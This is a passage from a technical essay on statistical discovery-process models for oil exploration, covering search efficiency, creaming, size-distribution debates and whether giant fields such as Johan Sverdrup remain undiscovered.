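| 10,000 | 10 | 0.3 |

By the halfway point, drillers with an efficiency of 2.5 have found about 82 of the 100 fields, compared with 50 under random search. All the fields in this example are the same size, so the falling yield comes entirely from drillers searching the best ground first.

Substituting the formula for A(n) into the formula for f gives 1 − e^(−cna/B), which is the Arps-Roberts formula with a separate efficiency for each size class. It also matches the waiting-time description of successive sampling, with c × a in place of size^β, except that each class has its own equation. Kaufman considers this an advantage because the analyst does not have to assume a particular distribution of field sizes, but also a weakness because the method leaves out interactions between discoveries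 in different classes.

Efficiency is hard to estimate early in a search. In simulations with 40 fields and a true efficiency of 2, the median estimate was zero after drillers had searched a tenth of the area, because the method usually had no solution. Once they had searched a fifth of the area, the median stayed between 1.8 and 2.2.

In the Denver basin, efficiency was about two to four for fields between 2 and 32 million barrels and close to one for small fields, so drillers were good at finding the larger fields early and found the small ones at a nearly constant rate.

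These estimates allow a rough calculation of β. Between the class of about 0.25 to 0.5 million barrels and the class of about 2 to 4 million, volume rises eightfold. Average area rises 3.2-fold and efficiency rises from about 1.4 to 2.6, so their product, c × a, rises about sixfold. Since 8^0.86 is about 6, β for volume is about 0.86. Random drilling would have given 0.56, because only the difference in area would have mattered. Two size classes in one basin are weak evidence, but they suggest that β is closer to 1 than to 0.5, which makes a giant field much less likely to stay undiscovered for long.

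### The Denver basin test

Drew and colleagues tested their method on drilling data from the Denver basin from 1949 to 1974. They chose this basin because it has only one major producing layer, which made a reliable record easier to compile. They made forecasts as if they were at an earlier date and compared them with what drillers later found.

One calculation covers fields of about 2 to 4 million barrels. By the end of 1957, drillers had found 34 of them and had covered 4,165 of an estimated 10,624 square miles, leaving 60.8 percent of the area unsearched. With an efficiency of 2.577, the share of fields still undiscovered was 0.608^2.577, or 27.7 percent. The 34 known fields were therefore 72.3 percent of the total, which implies 47 fields altogether.

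Drew and colleagues then forecast what more drilling would find. From 1958 to 1969 companies drilled 9,765 more wells. After adjusting for development wells, they calculated that the unsearched share would fall to 31.5 percent and the undiscovered share to 5.1 percent. Drew and colleagues forecast 10.6 new fields in this class, holding about 30 million barrels.

The main test covered every size class from about 0.25 to 33 million barrels. It used data to the end of 1954, which covered only 19 percent of the wells drilled by 1969, to forecast the discoveries of the next 15,195 wells. Bar charts show that the predicted and actual volumes agreed closely across the size classes, especially the larger ones. A second test used data from 3,638 exploratory wells drilled by the end of 1955 to forecast the results of the next 7,929, up to 1974. Predicted and actual volumes again agreed closely in most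 size classes.

This is good evidence that the method can work, with some reservations. The forecasts used the actual number of later wells, so they tested whether the method could predict how much a given number of wells would find, not how many wells companies would drill. Drew and colleagues also had the full record when they designed the method, and the basin was unusually simple.

The test is also least informative about the largest fields. Drillers had found only one field in the class above 33 million barrels, so Drew and colleagues made no efficiency estimate for it. They acknowledge that data on the larger classes are scarce, and that by the time there are enough data for a forecast, drillers have already found most of the large fields. The method is useful for predicting moderate-sized discoveries, but it doesn't establish whether one exceptional field remains.

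### When the search area grows

The estimate of the effective basin area rose quickly over the first 9,000 wells, drilled from 1949 to 1957. Drew and colleagues interpret this as drillers rapidly expanding their ideas of where oil might be. Companies drilled another 8,300 wells over the next ten years, but the estimate grew very little, which suggests they had found the limits of the area where oil might be.

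In 1969 the Union Pacific Railroad opened about 4,400 square miles of almost unexplored land to drilling, equal to about two-fifths of the effective area estimated for 1957. The estimated effective area began to rise again and continued until 1973, when wells started to crowd the new land too. Wells there were further apart, so the average ground covered per well also rose slightly. Drew and colleagues think opening this land may have made their forecast for 1974 slightly too low.

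Land ownership partly caused the plateau before 1969. An estimate of B based on drilling would be the same whether companies had run out of promising ground or a landowner had kept them off it. The effective area eventually reached about 10,000 square miles, one-fifth of the Denver basin. Drew and colleagues relied on the drillers' judgement that the other four-fifths was not worth exploring, and did not examine its geology. Their forecast therefore does not cover giant fields outside the area where companies were willing and able to drill.

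### Falling finds from an unlimited pool

In the area method, finds become rarer because drillers use up the fields. Meisner and Demirmen's creaming method assumes an unlimited supply of fields, and finds shrink because β falls by the same amount with each wildcat. According to Kaufman, Meisner and Demirmen also intended the falling β to account for changes in the success rate.

The method is easy to use when field sizes are lognormal. If the logarithms of the sizes have mean μ and variance σ², then drawing fields with probability proportional to size^β gives discoveries whose log sizes have a mean of

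μ + βσ²

The variance stays the same. Because β falls in a straight line as companies drill, so does the average log size of the discoveries.

Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt simulated fields with a median size of 403,000 barrels and a log variance of 3. For these fields, the median discovery is 8.1 million barrels when β is 1, 1.8 million when β has fallen to 0.5, and 403,000 when it reaches 0. The typical discovery shrinks twentyfold even though the mix of fields in the pool stays the same.

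A straight-line fall in β cannot continue forever. If β dropped to −1, explorers would favour the smallest fields, and the median discovery would hold only about 20,000 barrels. A later working paper, *Creaming*, instead uses a factor that decays exponentially, so it approaches zero without becoming negative. *Creaming* applies this version to the mature part of the Norwegian shelf and reports that it fits the data well.

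### Exhaustion or declining skill

A falling curve can therefore mean that explorers have found most of the large fields, that they have become worse at picking them out, or both. They could become worse at this if, for example, the remaining large fields lie in traps that surveys do not detect.

In the invented play of 111 fields, only one of them a giant, the next find after about 10 discoveries has an average size of about 4.7 if the pool is closed and β stays at 1. An unlimited pool with the same mix of sizes gives the same average once β has fallen to about 0.23. At that point, an analyst looking only at average find sizes could not tell the two causes apart.

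In the closed pool, the next find has about a 0.2 percent chance of being a giant, and the chance of at least one giant in the next 50 finds is at most 0.6 percent. In the unlimited pool, the next find has about a 2.4 percent chance of being a giant. The chance of at least one in the next 50 finds is about 70 percent if β stays at 0.23, and about 36 percent if β drops immediately to zero.

Measuring how much of the effective basin for large fields has been searched can help to show whether finds shrank because of exhaustion or declining skill. Exhaustion is the more likely cause if wells have covered nearly all of that ground, while declining skill becomes more plausible if much of it is still unsearched. In the Denver basin, Drew and colleagues found no trend in their yearly efficiency estimates from 1963 to 1969, which fits exhaustion better. But each year's estimate reused the discoveries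 of earlier years, so the seven estimates are not independent.

The discovery record alone may not be enough to determine both the number of fields and the efficiency of the search. Root and Schuenemeyer, who worked out the mathematics of the area method, found that when the two are estimated together, the best fit could be an infinite number of fields and an efficiency of zero. Over a limited stretch of drilling, a few fields searched efficiently can produce a record similar to that of a great many searched inefficiently. Root and Schuenemeyer avoided the problem by first estimating efficiency from how early the finds came, then calculating the number of fields.

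### A straight line for Australia

Forman and Hinde simplified the forecasting step further in 1985. According to Kaufman, they followed Meisner and Demirmen's lead and claimed that in some Australian basins the logarithm of field size falls in a straight line with the order of discovery. An analyst can then fit a line to the log sizes and extend it to future finds. On such a line, each discovery is on average a fixed percentage smaller than the one before. If each is 5 percent smaller, the typical find after 50 discoveries is about 8 percent as large as at the start.

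Forman and Hinde said they had checked the fit against simulated discoveries from a finite pool, sampled without replacement, but Kaufman found their check hard to follow. The check matters because Meisner and Demirmen derived their straight line by assuming an unlimited pool. If a finite pool can produce nearly the same line, a good fit doesn't show which kind of pool the explorers are drawing from.

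Kaufman also objected that the claim is testable only if it specifies precisely how the departures from the line are related to one another. Standard tests for a straight line treat the departures as independent, but in a finite pool they are not, because finding an unusually large field early removes it from later draws.

The chance of a late giant depends as much on how widely find sizes scatter around the line as on the line's slope. Suppose a giant would have to be at least 30 times the typical size the line predicts. If the natural logs of the sizes follow a bell curve around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 1.2 percent of finds would be that large. With the same line but a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.03 percent would be, which makes a giant about 35 times less likely.

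## Estimating what is left and whether a giant remains

When explorers find large fields first, fitting a size distribution to the discovered fields and assuming that the rest are similar greatly overestimates the sizes of the remaining fields. With β at 1, the median early find from a large pool like those that Kaufman and colleagues simulated is 8.1 million barrels, about twenty times the median for the whole pool. A curve fitted to such finds would imply that about one field in 14 holds more than 100 million barrels, when the true share is about one in 1,400.

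Analysts can't detect this problem from the quality of the fit, because early finds from a large lognormal pool are lognormal too. Kaufman points out that ordinary methods become valid only once explorers have found almost every field, when analysts no longer need them. *Analysis of the petroleum resources of the Norwegian Continental Shelf* reported that field sizes in the main confirmed North Sea plays fitted a lognormal distribution well, and based its forecast of undiscovered sizes on that distribution, though a good fit alone can't justify doing so. Sinding-Larsen, Lillestøl and Hood (2012), in *Distributions with Beta properties as a model for the parent size distribution*, concluded from Gulf of Mexico shelf data that the sizes of past discoveries do not reveal the shape of the distribution they came from.

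Companies may also leave small fields unreported, as *Observed oil and gas field size distributions* notes, so the record can contain too many large fields and too few small ones. To correct for this, an analyst has to model both field sizes and how explorers found the fields.

### Using the order of discovery

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the values that make the observed record most probable. In the 1975 model, these are the number of fields N, the two lognormal parameters μ and σ², and β unless the analyst fixes it at 1. The model assumes that field sizes are lognormal and that explorers find fields by successive sampling.

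A small invented play shows how the order of discovery helps. Every large field has a size of 10, every small field has a size of 1, and β is 1. Explorers have found five large fields (L) and seven small ones (S) in this order:

L L L S L S L S S S S S

For each possible combination of large and small fields at the start, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the successive finds. With five large fields and eight small ones, the first find is large with probability 50/58, the second with probability 40/48, and so on. The product of all 12 factors is 3.1 percent, the highest for any combination. With six large fields, the best-fitting number of small ones is 33, and the product is only 0.3 percent. The observed finds are therefore about ten times more probable if no large fields remain than if one does.

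This conclusion depends on β. If β were 0, the same record would favour, by less than two to one, a play with no large fields left.

The record is much less informative about small fields. It is more than half as probable with 20 small fields as with eight, so the play could easily have had 13 fields or 25. A short record may therefore leave N very uncertain but give useful evidence about large fields, if the analyst knows β.

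In a real play nobody knows the sizes of the undiscovered fields, so the likelihood has to average over all the sizes they might have. Barouch and Kaufman worked out how to do this in 1977, and Lee and Wang later applied the approach to many plays in western Canada. Tarach explains that one exact formula adds and subtracts enormous numbers that almost cancel, so computing it would require infeasible precision even for a modest number of discoveries. Analysts use numerical approximations instead.

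In 1988 Wang and Nair dropped the lognormal assumption and estimated the shape of the distribution of field sizes directly from 23 discoveries in a reef play in Alberta. Kaufman notes that such an estimate gives weight only to sizes that explorers have already found, so it can't give any chance to a field larger than the largest in the record. In the 1975 model, that chance depends on how the assumed lognormal curve continues beyond the data.

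### From an expected number to a probability

Tarach also shows how to estimate the number of undiscovered fields with Bayesian methods. He starts with a *Poisson* distribution, a standard distribution for counts, for the total number of fields N. For a known search effort t, the number of undiscovered fields is also Poisson. Its mean is the initial expected number of fields multiplied by the average chance that a field has escaped discovery.

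The same reasoning applies to fields larger than some size x. If m is the expected number of them still undiscovered, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − e^(−m)

In the hypothetical pool of 1,000 fields with a heavy tail, the expected number of undiscovered fields above size 100, m, was 0.01 when β was 1 and 2.1 when β was 0.5. The chance that at least one remained was therefore about 1 percent in the first case and 88 percent in the second. In practice the analyst does not know the search effort, t, either, so the final probability is an average over all plausible values of t, with more weight on those that fit the record better.

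### Weighting each find by its chance of discovery

Survey statisticians correct a biased sample with the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which counts each sampled item as 1 divided by its chance of being in the sample. A discovered field that had a 40 percent chance of being found counts as 2.5 fields, because explorers find about two of every five such fields.

In the invented play of 111 fields with β at 1, the chances of discovery after about 10 finds were 99.4 percent for the giant, 40 percent for each medium field and 5 percent for each small one. Suppose the 10 finds are the giant, four medium fields and five small ones. Dividing the number found in each size class by the chance of discovery gives estimates of about 1 giant, 10 medium fields and 100 small ones. These add up to 111 fields, which is the correct total.

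In a survey, the statistician usually knows each item's chance of selection. But *Estimation Under Biased Sampling from a Finite Population* (1989) points out that the size measure in discovery data depends on unknown values of the population. With Gordon's waiting times and β at 1, a field's chance of discovery depends only on its size and the search effort t, so the analyst needs to estimate only t.

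Gordon did this by *moment matching*, which means finding values at which estimates of the same quantity agree. For example, the analyst can estimate the number of fields and their total volume by weighting only the early finds, then again by weighting the whole record. The two estimates of each quantity should match. These two conditions determine two unknowns, the effort at the end of the early period and at the end of the record.

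According to Kaufman, a 1985 study proved that the method has a solution if the early finds are larger on average than all the finds on record, and simulations suggested that it then has only one. If finds have not become smaller, the method may have no solution.

In 1986 Andreatta and Kaufman proposed *anchored estimation*, in which the analyst takes one fact about the pool as known and uses it to calculate the chances of discovery. The anchor might be the number of fields or their total volume, which geologists sometimes estimate from the amount of oil-bearing rock. An error in the anchor changes the results, but it can have little effect on the estimated number of giants. In the 111-field play, the correct total volume is 300. If a geologist put it at 400, the same ten finds would imply about 169 fields instead of 111. The estimate for medium fields would rise from 10 to 14, but the one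 for giants only from 1.01 to 1.04.

For North Sea fields grouped into seven size classes, anchored estimation and maximum likelihood gave almost the same estimates. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it isn't independent evidence about the North Sea, because both methods assume successive sampling. Rabinowitz later extended the approach to account for dry holes and provided confidence intervals.

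Weighting methods scale up the counts of fields already found, so they always estimate zero remaining giants of a size that nobody has found yet. They are most useful for judging whether the pool contains more fields like the known ones.

### Adding geologists' judgement

For its 1989 national assessment, the US Geological Survey combined the discovery record with expert judgement. Kaufman explains that its geologists saw separate size distributions for the first, second and last thirds of the discoveries in a play, and each then chose a distribution for the fields still to be found. This let them use knowledge that the record lacked, but they did not use the discovery model for prediction.

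The assessment's average estimates were about 33 percent lower for undiscovered oil and 41 percent lower for undiscovered gas than those of 1981, and some industry experts and state geologists criticised its methods. A 1991 review published by the National Academy Press objected that the Survey had used the procedure for about 250 plays after apparently trying to validate it only once, on a very mature play. Kaufman suggested first projecting the decline curve from the discovery data, then asking geologists to adjust it for evidence that the model leaves out.

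### Matching fields to ranks

Lee and Wang developed another method, which the Geological Survey of Canada adopted for its assessments. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate N and the size distribution by maximum likelihood.
2. Calculate the likely size of the largest field in a pool of N fields, then the second largest, and so on.
3. Match each discovered field to the rank with the closest typical size.
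4. Treat every unmatched rank as an undiscovered field, whose size must lie between those of the nearest discovered fields above and below it.

The Survey applied this to the Slave Point-Golden play in western Canada, where companies had found 12 fields between 1970 and 1982. The model estimated that the play held 40 in total. The largest discovery ranked first, but the next largest, at 1.96 million cubic metres, ranked third. The model therefore predicted that a field larger than that was still undiscovered.

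With the Survey's parameters, the second-largest of 40 fields has a median size of about 2.7 million cubic metres and the third-largest about 1.8 million. The 1.96 million discovery is closer to the median for rank 3, but fields in a real pool rarely have exactly the median size for their rank, so it could easily be the second-largest.

Schuenemeyer, Kaufman and Faith (2016), in *Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?*, argued that rank matching contradicts the model behind it. Canada's system, PETRIMES, and a US Department of the Interior system, GRASP, both estimate the number and sizes of fields with a discovery-process model, which assumes that fields are sampled without replacement and in proportion to size. Both systems then fill the ranks with a procedure that drops this assumption. Schuenemeyer and colleagues found that this substantially changes the shape, location and spread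 of the predictions for the number and sizes of undiscovered fields, and reduces the apparent uncertainty about the total volume left.

A rough calculation for Slave Point-Golden shows how large the effect can be. If the Survey's parameters are correct and β is 1, the expected number of undiscovered fields above 1.96 million cubic metres is only about 0.04 by the time explorers have found 12 of the 40 fields. Rank matching predicts one, because it doesn't account for the fact that a field that large would probably have been found early.

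The procedure can also lead to the opposite mistake, ruling out a larger field that does exist. This can happen when discovered fields fill all the top ranks but the estimated N or size distribution is wrong.

### Forecasts for the Norwegian shelf

In *Log-normal creaming and the likelihood of discovering additional giant petroleum fields*, Lillestøl and Sinding-Larsen predict the remaining finds on the Norwegian shelf from a lognormal size distribution. Their later version, fitted to the mature part of the shelf, combines an unlimited pool of fields with an exponentially decaying preference for large ones, which they call the creaming factor.

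An analyst can use this model to estimate how large the next 10 or 50 finds are likely to be, but not how many fields remain, because the modeled pool never runs out. A giant would be certain in an endless series of finds, so any forecast must cover a limited number of them. The researchers intended the model to give useful predictions, not the best explanation of how explorers behave.

*Creaming* adds a Bayesian analysis that starts from priors favouring no particular parameter values and produces a probability distribution for the size of future finds. For estimating the chance of a giant, this has an advantage over using only the best-fitting parameters, because less likely values may contribute most of that chance.

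Recent Norwegian discoveries can illustrate this. The 21 finds of 2025 averaged about 20 million barrels of oil equivalent. Oil & Gas Journal's *Giant fields then and now* gives the usual definition of a giant as 500 million barrels. Suppose the next 50 finds are lognormal, with the same average and no further decline. The chance that they include a giant depends on the spread of the sizes:

| Standard deviation of log size | Median find (million barrels) | Chance of a giant in 50 finds |
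|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 9% |
| 2.0 | 2.7 | 20% |

If the three spreads are equally likely, the overall chance is about 10 percent, and two-thirds of it comes from the widest spread. These figures are an illustration, not a fitted forecast for Norway. They show why an average find size is not enough to estimate the chance of a giant.

An official estimate of the total has the same limitation. Oil & Gas Journal's *NPD sees optimism on Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2013) reports that the state directorate estimated undiscovered resources at 935 to 5,420 million cubic metres of oil equivalent, with an average of 2,980 million. That average could consist of more than 900 finds the size of those made in 2025, or of 37 fields just large enough to count as giants. The estimate also covers nearly the whole shelf, whereas the creaming forecasts apply only to the mature part.

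Besides the lognormal, a distribution from the Beta family also fits the available data reasonably well after rescaling, according to *Beta-creaming* (Lillestøl and Sinding-Larsen, 2015). A standard Beta distribution has a fixed maximum, while a lognormal has no upper limit. Two curves can therefore match the discovered fields but differ on whether a much larger field is possible.

### Lognormal or J-shaped

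Petroleum statisticians have also disagreed about how many of the smallest fields there are. In a lognormal distribution, the number of fields peaks at some size and declines below it, while in a *J-shaped* distribution, the number keeps rising as size falls.

In 1983 Schuenemeyer and Drew argued that the true distribution of field sizes is J-shaped and that recorded sizes look lognormal only because companies don't report unprofitable fields. Suppose the number of fields doubles in each smaller size class, giving 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. If companies report every field in the two largest classes but only 50, 10 and 2 percent of those in the next three, the recorded counts will be 10, 20, 20, 8 and 3. These counts peak in the middle classes only because so many small fields went unreported.

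Schuenemeyer and Drew found evidence of this effect in the Permian and Denver-Julesburg basins and the Gulf of Mexico. They used the Arps-Roberts model to estimate the true number of fields in 13 size classes.

Davis and Chang challenged this conclusion in 1989, using data from central Kansas and the Denver-Julesburg basin. They left out small fields to avoid the reporting problem, then tested whether the lognormal or the *Pareto* distribution better fitted the moderate and large ones. In a Pareto distribution, the number of fields falls by a constant factor each time size rises by a constant factor. They called the best-fitting Pareto curve "wildly optimistic" because it predicted far too many large fields.

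Schuenemeyer, Drew, Root and Attanasi replied in 1990 that this approach ignored the drilling record. In the Permian basin, companies had found small fields at a steady rate throughout its history, and the most common size of discovery had shrunk over time. Both patterns suggest a large supply of small fields missing from early records. Davis and Chang answered that the Permian was a poor test because companies had opened deeper layers while the shallow ones were maturing. In 1992, Kaufman considered the dispute unresolved.

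The evidence against each curve comes mostly from a different end of the size distribution. Davis and Chang's test is evidence against a Pareto curve for large fields, and the Permian record is evidence against a lognormal curve for small ones. A distribution could have very many small fields and still few giants.

The shape of the upper tail matters more to someone looking for a giant. Suppose a pool has 100 fields above 10 million barrels and 10 above 100 million. If the sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the expected number of fields is 1 above 1 billion barrels and 0.1 above 10 billion. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1 million barrels can match the same two counts, but its expected numbers above 1 billion and 10 billion are about 0.3 and 0.004.

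These are numbers before exploration begins. The difference between the two curves matters mainly if β is low or the search has barely started.

Missing small fields can still affect the estimate for giants indirectly. A lognormal curve has only two parameters, so fitting it to an incomplete set of small fields also changes its upper tail. Davis and Chang avoid this problem by fitting only the moderate and large fields, but this leaves them with less data.

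A theory of why field sizes look lognormal would help settle how far the curve extends. Kaufman found one plausible explanation in a 1981 paper, in which Brown and Saunders proved that sorting objects into ever finer categories can produce a lognormal distribution, whatever the objects are. Geologists sort fields in this way when they classify them by rock, age and type of trap. But the result holds in the limit of very fine sorting, so it doesn't guarantee that the curve is accurate for the few largest fields.

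### How a fit can go wrong

A wrong play boundary can distort β even when the model is correct for each play. Suppose explorers find fields of 10 and then 1 in one play, then fields of 100 and then 20 in another. In each play, they find the larger field first. An analyst who treated the sequence 10, 1, 100, 20 as a single play would get a best-fitting β of about −0.25, as though explorers preferred small fields. If they had explored the richer play first, the sequence would be 100, 20, 10, 1, and the best-fitting β would be infinite.

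Adelman and colleagues described this kind of bias in 1983. Underestimating β makes it seem more likely that a giant remains undiscovered, and overestimating it makes that seem less likely. A mixed record also hides the possibility that another play will open, as the second one did in this example.

The choice of distribution is hard to test with the small samples most plays provide. Kaufman cites a 1964 proof by Prokhorov that it is difficult to distinguish a lognormal distribution from several alternatives with fewer than 100 independent observations. These alternatives include the gamma distribution and a distribution with a tail so heavy that it has no finite average. The true upper tail could therefore be much thinner or much heavier than the fitted curve suggests. Discovery records are even harder to use because the fields are not independent draws from the distribution the analyst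 wants to identify.

### Checks on a forecast

Before estimating β, an analyst can test whether large fields came early by shuffling the order of discovery. In the record L L L S L S L S S S S S, the large fields came 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 7th. There are 792 ways to arrange five large and seven small finds, and in only seven of them, including the actual one, is the average position of the large fields this early or earlier. Chance alone would produce such a pattern less than 1 percent of the time. If chance would often produce the pattern in a record, the analyst has little basis for assuming that explorers have already found the giants.

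Simulated records can show whether the estimation method works. The analyst simulates many plays with a known N and β, keeps as many discoveries from each as the real play has, and fits the model to each set. If the estimates of N range from 50 to 500 when the true number is 100, the estimate from the real record deserves little confidence.

The analyst should also repeat the fit to the real data with other reasonable choices, such as a different upper tail, a different play boundary or a β of 0.5 instead of 1. If the estimated chance of a remaining giant stays between 1 and 3 percent across these fits, it is more useful than if it ranges from 1 to 60 percent. Repeating the fit without the largest discovery shows how much the estimate depends on that one field.

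Forecasting the second half of a record from the first is a more demanding test. The analyst fits the model to the early finds, simulates the later ones many times, and compares the results with what explorers found. Drew and colleagues' Denver basin forecasts were tests of this kind. The comparison should include the largest later find as well as the total volume, because a model can predict the total well and still miss a giant. It should also use the field sizes companies estimated at the time, since later reserve growth would give the forecast information nobody had then.

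A single play is a weak test of a small probability. If the forecast gives a 5 percent chance of a late giant and none appears, the true chance could have been 0.1 percent or 20 percent. With 40 plays and a 5 percent chance in each, about two should produce a late giant. If the forecasts are right, there is about a 13 percent chance that no play produces one and less than a 2 percent chance that six or more do. The analyst has to choose the plays without knowing which ones had late giants, because a list of famous late discoveries would make every model look too pessimistic.

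## Large fields found late and what they do to the forecast

Famous late discoveries can illustrate how a forecast fails, but they are too selective a sample for estimating how often that happens. The discovery-process model applies to a single play, so a giant field found late in a country or an ocean contradicts the model only if companies had already searched that field's play heavily.

### Three ways a giant can come late

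Companies sometimes miss a large field in a play they have drilled for decades. Such a *missed field* is evidence against the model, or at least against a high β, because it was in the pool from the start and was so large that they should have found it early.

A new geological idea can also open a play in an area that most explorers have dismissed. GEO ExPro's *Small is also beautiful* describes two examples from 2013 in the Norwegian Barents Sea. The Wisting structure lies only 250 metres below the seabed, where the rock is so cool that most explorers expected microbes to have degraded any oil. The Austrian company OMV drilled anyway and found up to 160 million barrels. At Gohta, Lundin Norway found oil in Permian carbonate rocks, a play that had worked in British waters in the 1970s but never in Norwegian ones. Shell had drilled lower down on the same prospect in 1986. Neither find was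 a proven giant, but both opened areas that a forecast based on older plays would have left out.

Finally, new technology or new permission to drill can open a play. The 1969 release of railroad land in the Denver basin is a small example of new permission.

A giant field in a newly opened play is outside the scope of a forecast for an older play, so it contradicts that forecast only if someone extended it to the whole region. Geologists can map where the water is too deep to drill, so plays that depend on better technology are easier to anticipate than plays that depend on ideas no one has had yet.

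### Deep water, Brazil and Guyana

For most of its history, the oil industry could not explore deep water. World Oil dates the first deepwater discovery, in the Philippines, to the mid-1970s. By 2008 companies had found over 100 billion barrels of oil equivalent in more than 400 metres of water, and the largest finds had come last, in the "pre-salt" play of Brazil's Santos basin. Offshore's *Petrobras, bp discover hydrocarbons in deepwater Campos basin* puts Brazil's whole pre-salt province at tens of billions of recoverable barrels.

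Brazil's giant fields appear about thirty years into a curve for all deepwater drilling, but near the start of a curve for the pre-salt play alone, where the model predicts large fields. Opening the play required both the idea that oil lay beneath the salt and the equipment to reach it. The effect on the forecast is the same whichever came last.

Guyana's offshore fields show the role of technology and access more clearly. DieselNet's *Rystad: Conventional oil discoveries continue to decline* (2025), which relays figures from the consultancy Rystad Energy, lists them among the standout finds since 2020 in frontier areas, which companies have barely explored. *Why Big Oil is warming to high-impact exploration*, by Flowers, Latham and colleagues, places ExxonMobil's Guyana discoveries among the most valuable of the past five years, in a group of plays under more than 1,500 metres of water.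 Companies had been searching for oil worldwide for a long time when they made these finds, but had only begun to explore this basin.

Bumerangue, a discovery bp announced in Brazil's Santos pre-salt in August 2025, is harder to classify. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *bp: 2025 Brazilian presalt discovery could hold 8 billion bbl OOIP*, the company estimates that the field holds 8 billion barrels of liquids in place, with a "wide range of uncertainty". S&P Global reported that Brazil's regulator had estimated 2.5 billion barrels in place before drilling. Both figures include oil that will stay in the ground. If bp could recover a third of its 8 billion, the field would yield about 2.7 billion barrels.

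That would make Bumerangue a giant found at least 17 years after the first large discoveries in its play, which is evidence against a high β. But Petronotícias' *BP inicia perfuração de poço de extensão no bloco de Bumerangue* (2026) notes that bp bought the rights in 2022 and has only just started its second well there. The delay may be partly due to when Brazil offered the block, and the size estimate could still change a great deal.

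### Johan Sverdrup

Johan Sverdrup is the hardest case for the model because neither deep water nor a closed border explains its late discovery. The field lies in shallow water near the coast and has simple geology, as a Statoil executive points out in Petoro's *Revitalising the industry*. Esso held the first licence there in 1965. Companies had drilled about 800 wildcats on the Norwegian shelf before 2010, the year of the discovery, based on Norskpetroleum's totals minus later wells. Ottesen, Selvikvåg and colleagues estimate the field's reserves at 2.2 to 3.2 billion barrels of oil equivalent, spread over about 200 square kilometres, in *Geology of the Johan Sverdrup field*.

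Energy Voice's *Statoil's Johan Sverdrup the industry's 200metre miss* reports that a 1967 well missed the Johan Sverdrup field by 200 metres and found sand full of water. A Norsk Hydro well also missed it in 1976, by 400 metres according to GEO ExPro and 600 metres according to Lindberg in *Discovering Johan Sverdrup*.

How surprising the delay is under the model depends on the search effort, which is unknown, but we can compare Johan Sverdrup with a smaller field. Suppose that in 2010 a field of 100 million barrels in the same play still had an 80 percent chance of being undiscovered. Johan Sverdrup, officially estimated at 2.7 billion barrels, is 27 times as large. With exponential waiting times, its chance of being undiscovered is 0.8 raised to the power 27^β. The table gives the result for this assumption and for a more thorough search.

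| β | Chance that Johan Sverdrup is undiscovered, if the smaller field's chance is 80% | The same, if the smaller field's chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 0.67 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | about 1 in 130 million |

The delay is unremarkable if β is 0.5 and the search was light, but very unlikely if β is 1, even after a light search. However, the field is famous because it was such a surprise, which creates a selection effect. Among 400 plays with one such field each, a 0.2 percent chance of such a delay would produce about one late giant.

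A circular field of 200 square kilometres has a radius of 8 kilometres, so missing its edge by a few hundred metres is bad luck, which the model allows for. The long delay that followed came from doubts about the geology. Lindberg explains that geologists questioned whether oil could have migrated through the Utsira High, the buried ridge where the field lies. After the disappointing wells, companies considered Jurassic targets there a poor bet for 32 years. Statoil drilled a dry well in 2001, gave back more than half of its licence area by the end of 2006, and twice declined to join Lundin in a neighbouring licence. In 2007 Lundin found the Edvard Grieg field in that licence, which showed that oil could cross the ridge. Both companies then pursued the prospect that became Johan Sverdrup.

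The model assumes that each unit of search effort gives a field of a given size the same chance of discovery. On the Utsira High, a few dry wells led the whole industry to stop looking, so the chance fell close to zero while drilling went on elsewhere. To include this, suppose that a share w of giants lies in ground that companies have written off. The chance that a given giant remains is then

w + (1 − w) × exp(−s^β t)

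This chance never falls below w, however much companies drill elsewhere. If the exponential term is 0.2 percent, a w of only 1 percent raises the chance to 1.2 percent, and a w of 10 percent raises it to about 10 percent. The drilling record provides little evidence about w because nobody has drilled the wells that would reveal it.

Johan Sverdrup is better classed as a missed field than as the product of a new play. Some would call it a new play because the discovery depended on a new view of where oil had migrated. On that reading it fits the model, since it came right after Edvard Grieg, near the start of the play. But Norsk Hydro's 1976 well had already targeted Jurassic sandstone, the rock that holds most of the field's oil, and Lundin's geologists used information from that well. Lundin Norway credits the discovery to a greater diversity of companies working with the "same data, theories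 and technology". The company had an interest in telling the story this way, but the earlier wells support it.

It also shows why the test should use sizes recorded at the time. Statoil drilled the western part in 2011, when people still thought it was a separate field. The first official estimate for that part was 188 to 406 million barrels, and the estimate for Lundin's part was in the same range. Neither estimate reached the 500 million barrels that usually define a giant field.

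### Why regional curves have steps

When companies open plays one after another, the regional curve rises steeply after each opening and then flattens. Suppose an old play holds 10 billion barrels, and companies find half of the remaining oil with every 100 wells. After 400 wells they have found 9.4 billion barrels, and the curve is nearly flat. A forecaster would correctly estimate that about 0.6 billion barrels remain in the play. If companies then open a second play of 6 billion barrels, the region has 6.6 billion left to find, more than ten times the forecast. If they find the new play's oil at the same pace, the curve is almost flat again after another 400 wells, at about 15 billion.

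*Multi-cycle* models allow for this. According to the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), they treat oil production as the sum of several geologically or technologically distinct cycles. An analyst can fit discoveries the same way, but the fit covers only cycles that have already begun.

Norway's national curve has two large steps after 1986, for the Ormen Lange and Johan Sverdrup fields. Ormen Lange looks late only because the national curve combines sea areas. Companies found it in 1997, 31 years after exploration began in the North Sea but only 17 years after it began in the Norwegian Sea, where the field lies, and Norskpetroleum counts it as a relatively early find there. Johan Sverdrup still looks late on the North Sea's own curve.

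A flattening curve can also suggest a total that is too low. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (2003) reports that curves fitted to British fields at different dates always levelled off, but at a higher total each time. The article is a polemic against forecasters who expected an early peak in oil production. It objects to drawing curves for countries and regions, but accepts that analysts can model field sizes in a uniform basin after enough exploration.

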